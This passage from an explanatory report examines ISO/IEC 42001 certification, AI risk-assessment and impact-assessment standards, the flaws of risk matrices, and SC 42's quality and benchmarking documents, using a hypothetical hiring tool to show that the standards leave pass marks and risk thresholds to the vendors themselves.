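| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| September 2024 | ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredits the certifier Schellman |
| December 2024 | RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, accredits BSI |
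| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| November 2025 | BSI announces accreditation by UKAS, the British accreditation body |
| March 2026 | BSI announces accreditation by ANAB |

Companies could therefore buy certificates for about nineteen months before the AI-specific rules for certifiers were published. Accreditation bodies that approved certifiers in this period had to rely on more general requirements. The early certificates are not worthless, but a buyer should know which rules applied. BSI, which appears in the table, both represents the United Kingdom in ISO and sells certification against ISO's standards.

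Outsiders cannot easily check a certificate. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks of suppliers' claims, found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in the public register of UKAS. CertSearch, an online database of certificates, does not let users list the certificates a given certifier has issued. The consultancy has an interest in reporting such gaps, but it has published its method and code.

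A certifier must confirm a certificate's status and scope on request. It does not have to release the statement of applicability, so a buyer who wants to know which controls the company left out has to ask the company.

### A hiring tool goes through the audit

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications and recommends the best ones for interview. The vendor applies for a certificate covering the development and supply of this tool. The auditors would look at the following, among other things.

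| What the auditors inspect | What they check | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Top management adopted it and told staff about it | The principles in it |
| Risk criteria and assessment | The criteria separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and the vendor applied them | Where the dividing line lies |
| Impact assessment | It covers effects on applicants and foreseeable misuse | How serious each effect is |
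| Statement of applicability | It gives reasons for including and excluding controls | Which controls are necessary |
| Test plans and results | The vendor defined its tests and criteria, and followed them | The measures, test data and pass mark |
| Training data records | The data meet the vendor's quality requirements | The requirements |
| Monitoring records | The vendor measured what it had planned to measure | What to measure, and how often |
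| Internal audits and corrections | The audits took place and the vendor dealt with the problems | The intervals between audits |

Suppose that in testing, the tool recommends 30% of the men and 18% of the women for interview. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.6. Under the vendor's risk criteria, a ratio below 0.5 is unacceptable, so the tool passes. The vendor has documented the limit, run the test and had a manager accept the remaining risk. An auditor may think the gap is far too wide, but can report a nonconformity only against a specific requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirement about the size of the gap.

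A competitor's tool is fairer, with a ratio of 0.7, but the competitor has set itself a minimum of 0.8. If it releases the tool without treating the risk or recording a manager's decision to accept that risk, the auditors can find a nonconformity. The vendor with the less fair tool would pass this part of the audit more easily.

The same holds for errors. The vendor might test how often its tool agrees with experienced recruiters and set the pass mark at 70% or 90%, or it might choose a different test.

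The auditors could still challenge an impact assessment that never considered the effects on applicants, or criteria too vague to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The audit team must know the laws that apply to AI, and the vendor must commit in its policy to meeting applicable requirements. But under the general auditing rules, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", so a certificate would not settle whether the tool breaks discrimination law. It also does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out.

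ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the vendor has achieved the objectives of its management system. This gives the vendor some incentive to meet its objectives, but also a reason to keep them modest.

There is a good argument for not setting numerical limits in the standard. It applies to spam filters and medical software as well as hiring tools, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. The process can also be useful without a threshold. An impact assessment might lead a vendor to compare results for men and women for the first time. The vendor would then have a record of the gap and of the manager who accepted it, which a customer or a court could ask to see. However, the customer cannot infer from the certificate that the gap is small.

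### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports a claim about the people and procedures behind a product, whereas a product certificate, such as one for the child-resistant packaging described earlier, supports a claim about the product itself. The standard does not certify "the safety or security of a deployed" system, according to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI that controls physical equipment. That paper proposes keeping the audit finding as it is and adding a separate diagnosis of the system, and it tries out the method on a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

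Other schemes already examine individual systems. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has an assessment catalogue, much like a detailed questionnaire, that guides an assessor through an AI system. According to *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, which includes a certification process. A buyer of the hiring tool would learn more about its treatment of women from such a rating than from the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, provided the test data resembled the buyer's applicants.

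SC 42 is working on this gap too. A draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007, would give a framework and guidance to people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets out what an assessor examines, the requirements that apply and the method used. The draft could make schemes more consistent, but each scheme would still need to take its requirements, including any fairness or safety thresholds, from another source.

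### How many certificates exist, and who holds them

There appears to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source is the ISO Survey, which counts certificates for each standard annually. Its 2024 results, given in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), cover 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. They include 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

The survey's count of ISO 9001 certificates rose 76% from 837,978 a year earlier, more likely because of changes in reporting than because of a rush of new certificates. IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) explains that the survey counts only certificates from certifiers whose accreditation body belonged to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). That association closed at the start of 2026, and its website now refers readers to a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

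AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned web page, reports that more than 100 organisations were certified within 18 months of the standard's publication. This is weak evidence, but the order of magnitude is plausible, given how recently accredited certification began. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption "thin" for the same reason.

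Several major AI developers hold a certificate. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced one in November 2024 that covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. The first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies, and the certificate concerns how AWS manages the service, not how those companies develop their models.

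Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and IBM's Granite models were certified later, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. AWS had announced its own certificate two months before Anthropic's, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first. AI Era reports that Microsoft has extended the scope of its certificate to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and plans to add GitHub Copilot and other products. The scope stated on each certificate matters because a company listed as a holder could be certified for one product or for dozens.

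### Do certified organisations behave better?

Certified organisations might do better than others because careful organisations are more likely to apply, which economists call selection, or because the work of getting and keeping a certificate improves what they do. A buyer choosing between two vendors may not mind which explanation is right, as long as the certified vendor is the better one. It matters much more to a government considering compulsory certification, because if the whole advantage comes from selection, forcing careless companies to get certificates will not make them careful.

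To tell the two apart, researchers would have to track companies that get a certificate and similar companies that do not, from before certification until well after it. If the certified companies had the better record before certification, that points to selection. If their lead then grows, certification may have contributed.

Such a comparison could still mislead, because researchers can match companies only on recorded characteristics, such as size and industry. Matching cannot remove the influence of, say, an ambitious new manager who both seeks a certificate and improves the testing.

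No study of this kind appears to exist for ISO/IEC 42001. One would be difficult to carry out because AI systems can fail in very different ways and there is no common set of records to compare. Companies also seek certificates for different reasons. When KPMG Canada (2026), which advises companies on AI, announced its own certificate, it said it had gained "practical experience and insights we can share with clients". That is a legitimate motive, but it would apply whether or not the certificate improved the firm's use of AI.

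A good study would also need a measure of harm that does not depend on the companies' own reporting, such as independent tests of their products before and after certification. One of the Annex A controls calls for a way for outsiders to report harm from an AI system. A company that sets one up will probably receive more reports than a company without one, even if its systems do less harm.

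## How do the ISO/IEC standards tell organisations to assess risk?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its AI risks, and two other SC 42 documents explain how. ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, covers risk management in general. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, covers the effects of an AI system on people. Both are guidance, so neither leads to a certificate.

### A general risk standard, adapted to AI

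ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), supplements ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, which apply to any organisation and any kind of risk. The two documents have the same clause structure. ISO/IEC 23894 takes eight principles from ISO 31000 and gives no AI-specific advice on three of them. Many of its clauses mainly refer the reader to the matching clause of ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents.

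The process runs in a loop. The table applies it to the hiring tool from the previous section.

| Step | What the organisation does | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set scope and criteria | Decides what to cover and how to judge whether a risk matters | The vendor sets a limit on wrongly rejected applicants |
| Identify | Looks for events that could affect its objectives, and for their sources | The training data include few applicants over 50 |
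| Analyse | Estimates the consequences and how likely they are | The vendor estimates how many older applicants the tool would wrongly reject |
| Evaluate | Compares the estimate with the criteria | The estimate is above the limit |
| Treat | Avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk | The vendor collects more data and retrains the tool |
| Monitor and review | Checks whether the risk has changed | The vendor compares rejection rates every quarter |

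Most of this guidance would apply to any organisation, but some of it is specific to AI. An organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, according to the text reproduced by iTeh Standards. It should manage risk for each AI project as well as for the whole business, and expect some systems to change after release because they keep learning. If an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two. It should talk to outsiders, who can help define fairness criteria and spot bias.

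ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* gives the headings of two annexes that organisations can work from, one listing objectives and the other listing sources of risk. The eleven objectives are fairness, safety, privacy, security, robustness, accountability, transparency and explainability, ease of maintenance, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and a supply of good data for training and testing. The seven sources of risk are a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, the level of automation, machine learning itself, hardware problems, life cycle problems, and immature technology.

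A risk team can pair items from the lists. Pairing fairness with machine learning might lead it to notice a shortage of older applicants in the training data. Pairing safety with the level of automation might lead it to ask who would notice a wrong output before anyone acted on it. This helps the team find risks, but if it writes "fairness" in its risk register, it still has to choose a measure and a limit.

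SC 42 is also preparing TS 25568, which gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed it as a committee draft.

### Asking about people instead of the organisation

A risk assessment under ISO 31000 starts from the organisation's objectives, while an impact assessment starts from the people the system affects, whether or not those effects harm the organisation.

The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) outlines the steps of an impact assessment. The organisation first decides when to carry one out, who is responsible and who approves the result. It also sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts. It then describes the system, including its purpose, intended and unintended uses, data and models, and where and in which languages people will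 use it. Next, it identifies the people directly affected and other interested parties, and works through the benefits and harms for them. It also considers failures and foreseeable misuse, and records what it will do in response. The annexes include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a template.

For the hiring tool, the heading on languages might prompt the vendor to ask what happens to applicants who write in their second language. These applicants are not the vendor's customers, so a discussion of sales targets would probably have missed them.

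An impact assessment also covers effects that are certain. Suppose an employer buys the tool to cut its recruitment staff from ten people to four. The six job losses are planned, so there is little uncertainty about them and they may never appear in a risk register. An impact assessment would still cover them because they affect people.

ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 23894, and organisations can use the results of an impact assessment in their risk assessment. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should also consider effects on individuals and societies. But an impact assessment does not determine what the organisation must do next, so a company could accurately describe a serious harm to applicants and then decide that it was acceptable.

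### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so an unexpectedly successful product launch counts as a risk. In product safety, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition covers only harm to people, not good outcomes or setbacks to the company's plans.

The second definition also comes from ISO and IEC, in their Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write safety standards. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges in a note that International Standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion. The EU's AI Act uses the product safety definition, so the dispute over AI standards is partly about which of two ISO traditions to follow.

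The choice affects which events an organisation writes down.

| Event | Risk to the vendor's objectives? | Risk of harm to people? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects qualified women | Yes, if fairness is one of the objectives or the vendor expects lawsuits or lost sales | Yes |
| An employee looks at applicants' files without permission | Yes, if privacy is an objective or discovery would be costly | Yes |
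| A rival releases a cheaper tool | Yes | No |
| The tool sells better than planned | Yes, a positive one | No |

The choice of definition also affects how large a risk looks. Suppose a flaw in the tool leads it to reject 300 qualified women a year. Few of them would find out why, so the vendor puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2% a year and the cost at €500,000. The expected cost is €10,000 a year and repairing the flaw would cost €200,000, so a vendor that looked only at its finances would leave the flaw alone. Under the product safety definition, the vendor would have to record an almost certain harm to about 300 people every year. It would not record the lawsuit, because that harms only the vendor.

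Risk treatment changes as well. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to share a risk, for example by buying insurance. This would protect the vendor against the cost of the lawsuit, but the women would still not get interviews.

The ISO 31000 definition is convenient for a company's board, which can use a single process to weigh safety against costs, delays and opportunities. ISO/IEC 23894 also lists fairness, privacy and safety as objectives, so a vendor that adopted these would record the 300 women under either definition. The weakness is that a vendor chooses its own objectives and can leave these out.

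The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, compared ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) and listed four mismatches. The standards' objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from the Act's. They focus on organisations and contain little about products. They offer mostly guidance and few requirements. They also leave technical gaps. The third point understates how many requirements ISO/IEC 42001 contains, though these concern the organisation.

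CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as a European standard in February 2024. This did not make it a harmonised standard, and it would be a poor candidate for one because it contains only guidance.

### The European draft

JTC 21 declined to develop a risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specifics of the European context, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). It drafted its own instead, EN 18228, which went out for public enquiry in May 2026. At 71 pages, the draft is much longer than ISO/IEC 23894, and it contains requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the draft is for providers of AI systems and "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

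The draft takes its definition of risk from Guide 51 but changes the definition of harm. It keeps harm to health and adds interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these. Under the definitions in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an interference need not cause any loss. For example, reading a person's private data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens and they never learn of it.

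A provider would first set criteria for acceptable risk. It would then identify hazards from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimate and evaluate the risks, and move on to testing and risk control. Article 9 of the AI Act sets the order of the controls. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add protective measures for risks it cannot eliminate, and then provide information and training for users. A vendor could not just warn about older applicants in the manual if it could have collected better data.

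After applying the controls, the provider evaluates each remaining risk and then all of them together, because ten small risks to the same group of applicants may add up to a large one. The provider must also keep collecting information after the system is on the market.

Fundamental rights are harder to fit into this process than injuries. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to interfere with under certain conditions. An acceptable rate of violations would make little sense for an absolute right. For a qualified right, somebody has to decide whether the conditions hold, which is more a legal judgement than an engineering one. An annex covers acceptability criteria for rights, but the field has little experience to draw on. Prinzie, in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*,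 a post on a European standards forum, notes that methods exist for judging which health and safety risks are acceptable but are lacking for risks to fundamental rights.

The draft and ISO/IEC 23894 also differ on who decides what risk is tolerable. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the organisation's governing body sets its "risk appetite", or how much risk it is willing to take. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This is a more demanding standard, at least on paper, because a vendor could not defend a risk by saying that its board accepted it. But the provider still writes the criteria. The draft describes consulting affected people, or groups that represent them, as useful, but its scope states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

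### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations rate their risks on a matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 requires a matrix, but IEC 31010, the companion standard on assessment techniques, includes it as an option.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The simplest case has two rows and two columns. Probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each at 0.5.

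| | Loss below 0.5 | Loss of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates a risk with a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.51 as "high", because both numbers are just above the dividing line. The expected loss (probability multiplied by loss) is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. A second risk has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 1.0, the worst possible. The matrix rates it "medium", although its expected loss is 0.49, nearly twice as large. A company that dealt with its "high" risks first would therefore start with the risk that has the smaller expected loss.

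Risk matrices are even less reliable when the more severe risks are also the rarer ones, which is common. Suppose the probability and loss of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability and a loss of 0.375 each is "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14. One with a probability of 0.15 and a loss of 0.6 is "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.09. In this case every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless", since a company would do better by choosing between the risks at random.

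A finer grid reduces ranking errors but does not eliminate them. Many companies score probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. With five equal steps, a risk with probability 0.61 and severity 0.61 scores 4 × 4 = 16, while one with probability 0.59 and severity 1.0 scores 3 × 5 = 15. The first risk scores higher, although its expected loss is 0.37 and the second's is 0.59.

Expected loss is not the only sensible way to rank risks, because people may want extra protection against disasters. But that does not justify the matrix's ratings in the two reversed pairs above that begin with a risk just over the line. In both, the matrix gives the lower rating to the risk with the worst possible loss.

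The better defence of risk matrices is that the numbers often do not exist. Nobody has reliable statistics on how often a new hiring tool will mislead a recruiter, and there is no agreed unit for the loss of privacy. Under the European draft, severity does not have to be a number. When numbers are missing, a matrix gives an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel manager a common format. If the engineer rates a failure as rare and the personnel manager rates it as likely, they have found a disagreement worth investigating. A matrix can also separate trivial risks from obviously serious ones.

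This supports using a matrix to start a discussion, but it is a weak reason to decide whether to release a system by the colour of a cell. Organisations can reduce the danger by recording the estimates and reasons behind each rating and reviewing risks near the boundary between two ratings. They should use the numbers from test results where they have them.

### What the user has to decide

The largest decision that the standards leave open is how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act does not settle it either. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, and these must suit the system's purpose. The vendor of the hiring tool would therefore need a pass mark, but it would choose the number. (Some standards for safety equipment do set numerical failure targets.)

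This choice matters because it also gives meaning to vague terms elsewhere in the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that the risk management system will help providers work out what counts as an "effective" level of human oversight or "appropriate" statistical properties for their data. A provider that tolerates more risk can therefore justify less oversight.

Lawmakers could instead demand the lowest achievable risk. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act came close to this by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called that test unworkable, especially if read narrowly. A provider can nearly always run one more test or add one more reviewer, so the rule sets no stopping point. The paper argued for a test of reasonableness that takes costs and benefits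 into account, with regulators and affected people having a say in what is reasonable.

Until regulators or courts set such limits, a buyer can at least ask a vendor what its acceptability criteria are and when it adopted them. The date matters because a vendor that already has its test results can choose a limit its product meets.

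## What do ISO and IEC say about benchmarking AI systems?

SC 42 has several documents on the quality, measurement and benchmarking of AI systems. They name many qualities and define measures for some of them, but the organisation doing the testing has to set the pass marks. If a standard fixed both the measure and the pass mark in advance, vendors could not choose one to suit their own results.

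### A list of qualities

ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems*, published in June 2023, is an organised list of the properties that make a system good. It extends SQuaRE, a series of ISO/IEC standards on software quality. According to its scope, people can use the model as a shared vocabulary for specifying and measuring quality, and to check whether a list of requirements has gaps.

The model divides product quality into eight characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. Each has sub-characteristics, most of which also apply to ordinary software. The table shows the sub-characteristics that SC 42 added or changed for AI. The meanings paraphrase CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft of a second edition.

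| Characteristic | Sub-characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functional adaptability (added) | The system learns from data or from its earlier actions, and uses this in later predictions |
| Functional suitability | Functional correctness (changed) | The results are as precise as they need to be, though usually not in every circumstance |
| Usability | User controllability (added) | A user can intervene in time |
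| Usability | Transparency (added) | The people concerned receive appropriate information about the system |
| Reliability | Robustness (added) | The system stays equally correct under any circumstances |
| Security | Intervenability (added) | An operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |

A separate model, "quality in use", covers what happens when people use the system. Its characteristics are effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk, and context coverage (how well the system works across the situations it is meant for). Neither model has a heading for fairness, but a note in the draft second edition mentions it as part of "societal and ethical risk mitigation", along with privacy and labour practices.

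The second edition would add safety as a ninth product characteristic, following a revision of the general software model. It would also add environmental sustainability and a third model, for AI services. National bodies voted on the draft until 12 March 2026, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

None of these definitions specifies how much of a quality a company's system needs. No system could stay correct under all circumstances, so anyone testing robustness has to decide which circumstances count. The draft warns against reading functional adaptability on a scale from bad to good, because a system that learns from its own choices can become more likely to repeat unhelpful ones. For example, a hiring tool that learned only from the applicants it had recommended would never get evidence that it had rejected good ones.

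### Guidance without numbers

ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (January 2024), explains to developers how to evaluate each quality on the list. It "does not state exact measurements and thresholds", on the grounds that these vary with the nature of each system.

For many sub-characteristics, the guidance is a single sentence that refers the reader to ISO/IEC 25023, which contains measures for software in general. The guidance on qualities specific to AI is more detailed. To evaluate functional correctness, a developer might ask a panel of experts to review the results, compare the system with the method it replaces, or run field trials. For robustness, the developer defines the normal operating conditions, tests the system in them, and then tests it with rare and abnormal events to find where it fails. The developer should then decide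 whether the system is "robust enough for potential future needs".

TS 25058 gives sensible advice on what to test. A company that followed it might learn that an operator needs eight seconds to take control of a delivery robot, but it would still have to decide for itself whether eight seconds is too long. SC 42 has marked the document for revision.

### Measures for classification and data

SC 42 does define measures in TS 4213, from October 2022, which covers classification, or sorting items into classes such as "spam" and "not spam". India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Two of its formulas are:

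Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP stands for true positives, the items that the system correctly puts in the class of interest. FP stands for false positives, the items it wrongly puts in that class, and FN stands for false negatives, the items in that class that it misses.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and experienced recruiters would interview 50 of them. A hiring tool recommends 60 people, 40 of whom are among the recruiters' 50. Its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall is 40/50, or 0.80. It makes 30 mistakes (20 wrong recommendations and 10 missed applicants), so its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97%.

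A tool that rejected everyone would have an accuracy of 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 rejections would be correct, but its recall would be zero. TS 4213 therefore advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

The document also sets requirements for a fair comparison. Testers must use the same test data for every model, and none of those data may overlap with the training data. They must not change the hardware during the assessment or use information from the test set to tune a model.

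A model's test score can be too high even when the training and test data contain different samples. In one of the document's examples, a model learns to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both sets, the model can identify the voice instead of the accent. Its score will then overstate how well it classifies new speakers. Keeping each speaker's recordings in only one of the two sets prevents this.

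A company can conform to TS 4213 with a bad model, even one with a recall of 0.10, as long as it tests the model properly. The document does not cover benchmarking except in two annexes, one summarising some results from machine-learning benchmark tests and the other on a medical measure.

A planned standard, ISO/IEC 4213, would extend the work to regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation, according to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106*. The ISO/IEC 5259 series extends an older data quality model to AI, and its part 2 covers data quality measures. One simple measure is the share of records with nothing missing. If 8% of the applications in a training set lack a work history, the vendor can report that figure but needs a separate rule to decide whether to use the data.

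### Can benchmarks depend on the use?

ISO/IEC TR 42106, SC 42's report on benchmarking, examines whether benchmarks could vary with a system's complexity and context of use. Its introduction compares two uses of income estimates. A company uses a simple statistical model to choose which advertisements people see, while a bank uses a large neural network to decide on housing loans. An error by the company might show somebody the wrong advertisement, but an error by the bank might leave a family without a home.

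The report proposes "differentiated benchmarking", in which an organisation would test different systems for different qualities and compare them with different reference values. Requirements would increase with the potential for harm, so an advertiser would not have to produce all the documentation required of a bank.

The final draft that ISO/IEC circulated in December 2025 lists measures for a dozen common AI tasks, such as object detection and summarising text. According to the draft, existing measures mainly concern functional suitability, and there appear to be none for reliability, maintainability, usability or security.

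A measure that suits one setting can also be misleading in another. Hospitals' prediction models are often scored by combining precision and recall over all patients. According to the draft, this assumes that there are enough staff to act on every warning. If nurses can make only ten extra visits a day, the hospital needs to know how many of the ten highest-ranked patients are really at risk.

### How an average can hide a failure

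The final draft's example of object detection is easier to follow with numbers. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well a system finds one class of object without raising false alarms. Developers often report the mean over all classes. Suppose the system in a driverless car recognises nine classes of street sign, each with an average precision of 0.95, and pedestrians with only 0.50. The mean is:

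(9 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.905

A buyer who asked for a mean of at least 0.90 would accept this car, even though it is bad at detecting people.

The average is distorted because it gives a sign the same weight as a person. ISO/IEC instead attributes the distortion to the system being likely to meet unimportant objects more often than important ones, but in a plain average over classes, pedestrians count for one tenth however often they appear in the test images. TS 4213 concerns classification, but its advice is useful here. It recommends an unweighted average over classes when every class matters equally, and requires testers to report why they chose their type of average. The buyer could also set a separate minimum score for pedestrians.

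Overall quality scores can hide failures in the same way. *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024) describes a score that divides each measurement by a benchmark, weights the results and adds them up. A system's speed could make up for poor accuracy unless the weights prevented it. The benchmark is the best value so far, so each result shows how close a product is to the leader, which could itself be unsafe if every product on the market is.

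### Three frameworks for choosing benchmarks

TR 42106 examines three kinds of framework that might tell an organisation which benchmarks to use.

**Management frameworks**, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, help an organisation find its risks and decide which processes to control. The 2024 ISO/IEC committee draft stated that management standards "cannot by themselves produce trustworthy products" and need technical standards on testing and benchmarking to supplement them. A later version added that management standards contain no target values, but that organisations could use benchmarks to supply these. SC 42 had removed both passages by the final draft. That may have been ordinary editing, but the point about target values is correct, as the hiring tool's audit showed.

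**Classification frameworks** sort systems by risk and attach duties to each class. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for example, proposed five classes, from systems with little or no potential for harm to systems that should be banned. Such schemes are easy to document and familiar to regulators. The final ISO/IEC draft contains two objections to them. People who judge from experience tend to underestimate rare events, so they may put a system in too low a class. A single scale also cannot show, for example, that a system is physically harmless but dangerous to privacy.

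The report itself proposes **levels of specification**. Software engineers often describe a routine module with a simple flowchart and a critical one in much more detail. Similarly, each level of potential harm would have its own table, with qualities along the top and actions such as "model evaluation" down the side. The cells would name the standards to apply. Two companies that referred to the same level would then mean the same set of tests.

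The 2024 ISO/IEC draft includes a sample table for low-risk systems, with eight qualities and eight actions. Only five of the 64 cells are filled, and they name documents such as TS 4213, which has no pass marks. The rows for data integrity and decision-making oversight are empty. The draft also acknowledges that potential harm is a continuous spectrum, so the boundaries between levels could be arbitrary. The same could be said of the 80% limit for child-resistant packages, which is still useful.

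### Three cases

The report then tries out existing frameworks on three AI systems. The first recommends training courses using data from about 120,000 employees and 5,000 courses. The second is a customer service chatbot. The third groups sequences of nursing orders to suggest clinical pathways, which are typical schedules of hospital care. The details below come from the 2024 committee draft.

| System | How its developers measured it | Main risk | Missing measure, according to the draft | Class in the German scheme |
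|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recommender | Share of the recommended courses that employees actually took | Bias in the training data | Precision or a similar score for each group of employees | 1 or 2 |
| Customer chatbot | Correct recognition of what customers want, questions resolved, satisfaction | Ambiguous messages and mixed languages | Average number of prompts needed to recover from a misunderstanding | 1 or 2 |
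| Clinical pathways | Complexity of the pathways, patients' length of stay | Differences within and between hospitals | Patients' satisfaction with treatment, compared across hospitals | 4 or 5 |

For each system, ISO/IEC looked for the most relevant control in ISO/IEC 42001. It identified the control on assessing effects on individuals and groups for the recommender and the pathways, and the control on verification and validation for the chatbot. The draft called these steps necessary but insufficient because the standard was "silent on any specific benchmarks" for the quality in question.

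The German scheme did not fill the gap. It would require a risk assessment for a class 2 system, but the draft assumed that the organisation would do this much as ISO/IEC 42001 describes, so the same problem remains. The clinical system fell into class 4 or 5, so the scheme did not settle whether a hospital could use it under strict conditions or not at all.

The draft concluded that current approaches to standardisation were necessary but not sufficient for this kind of benchmarking. SC 42 revised the draft before publication but kept all three cases. According to its introduction, the published report "identifies gaps in current frameworks", and filling these gaps could lead to guidance.

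The criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is fair, but the draft's suggestions are also not benchmarks, which it defines as reference points. For example, "average number of prompts" is a measure that would need a value, such as two prompts, to serve as a benchmark. The draft also did not apply its proposed levels of specification to any of the three systems, so the cases are evidence of a gap but do not show how to close it.

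### Does context rule out thresholds?

SC 42 leaves out thresholds because the right value depends on how a system is used. As with ISO/IEC 42001, this is a good argument against a single value for all AI systems.

Benchmarking is also difficult in practice. Trenta, a member of an Italian standards committee on AI, distinguishes "local" benchmarking, in which an organisation measures its own product against its own target, from "global" benchmarking, which compares different products. An organisation can always do the first, but the second is much harder because even a simple task like classifying images allows thousands of combinations of models, algorithms and training data. Some systems also keep learning after the test, so the result goes out of date. Some vendors avoid this by selling a "frozen" device that no longer learns.

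However, the context argument does not rule out a committee setting a value for one use. The committee for child-resistant packages did so for one kind of product, and another committee could do the same for pedestrian detection in cars at city speeds.

Trenta points to a small existing example in AI, F.748.11, an International Telecommunication Union standard for comparing the processors that run neural networks. It specifies a model (ResNet-50), a data set (ImageNet) and a target accuracy of 74.9% for the model's first guess. So a standard can contain a target value once it has fixed the task and the data. Agreeing on a value for loans may be harder, because the people affected by the errors are not the ones who choose the system.

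A fixed threshold can also do harm. Developers who know the test data can tune their systems to the test without making them better at the job. The final draft of TR 42106 warns that leaderboards, which rank models on shared test data, are especially vulnerable to this. A standard with a threshold would therefore need test data that developers had not seen, and somebody would have to pay to keep replacing that data. Vendors might also treat the threshold as a target and stop improving their systems once they reached it.

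These are reasons to design thresholds carefully, but omitting them also causes problems. Nobody could tell from an SC 42 document on quality whether a driverless car with an average precision of 0.50 for pedestrians should be on the road. According to Trenta, an evaluation can produce either a score or a pass/fail result. Scores suit industry and users, while a pass/fail result, which requires a threshold, is enough for certification.

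Who sets the value matters most when other people bear the consequences. A bank that sets its own limit also decides how many families it will wrongly refuse, whereas an advertiser mostly risks its own money. TR 42106 proposes that the demands on a system should grow with its potential for harm. If that is right, high-risk uses are the best place to start setting common values, but the only sample table in the 2024 draft was for low-risk systems.

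## Can a standard say when an AI system is fair?

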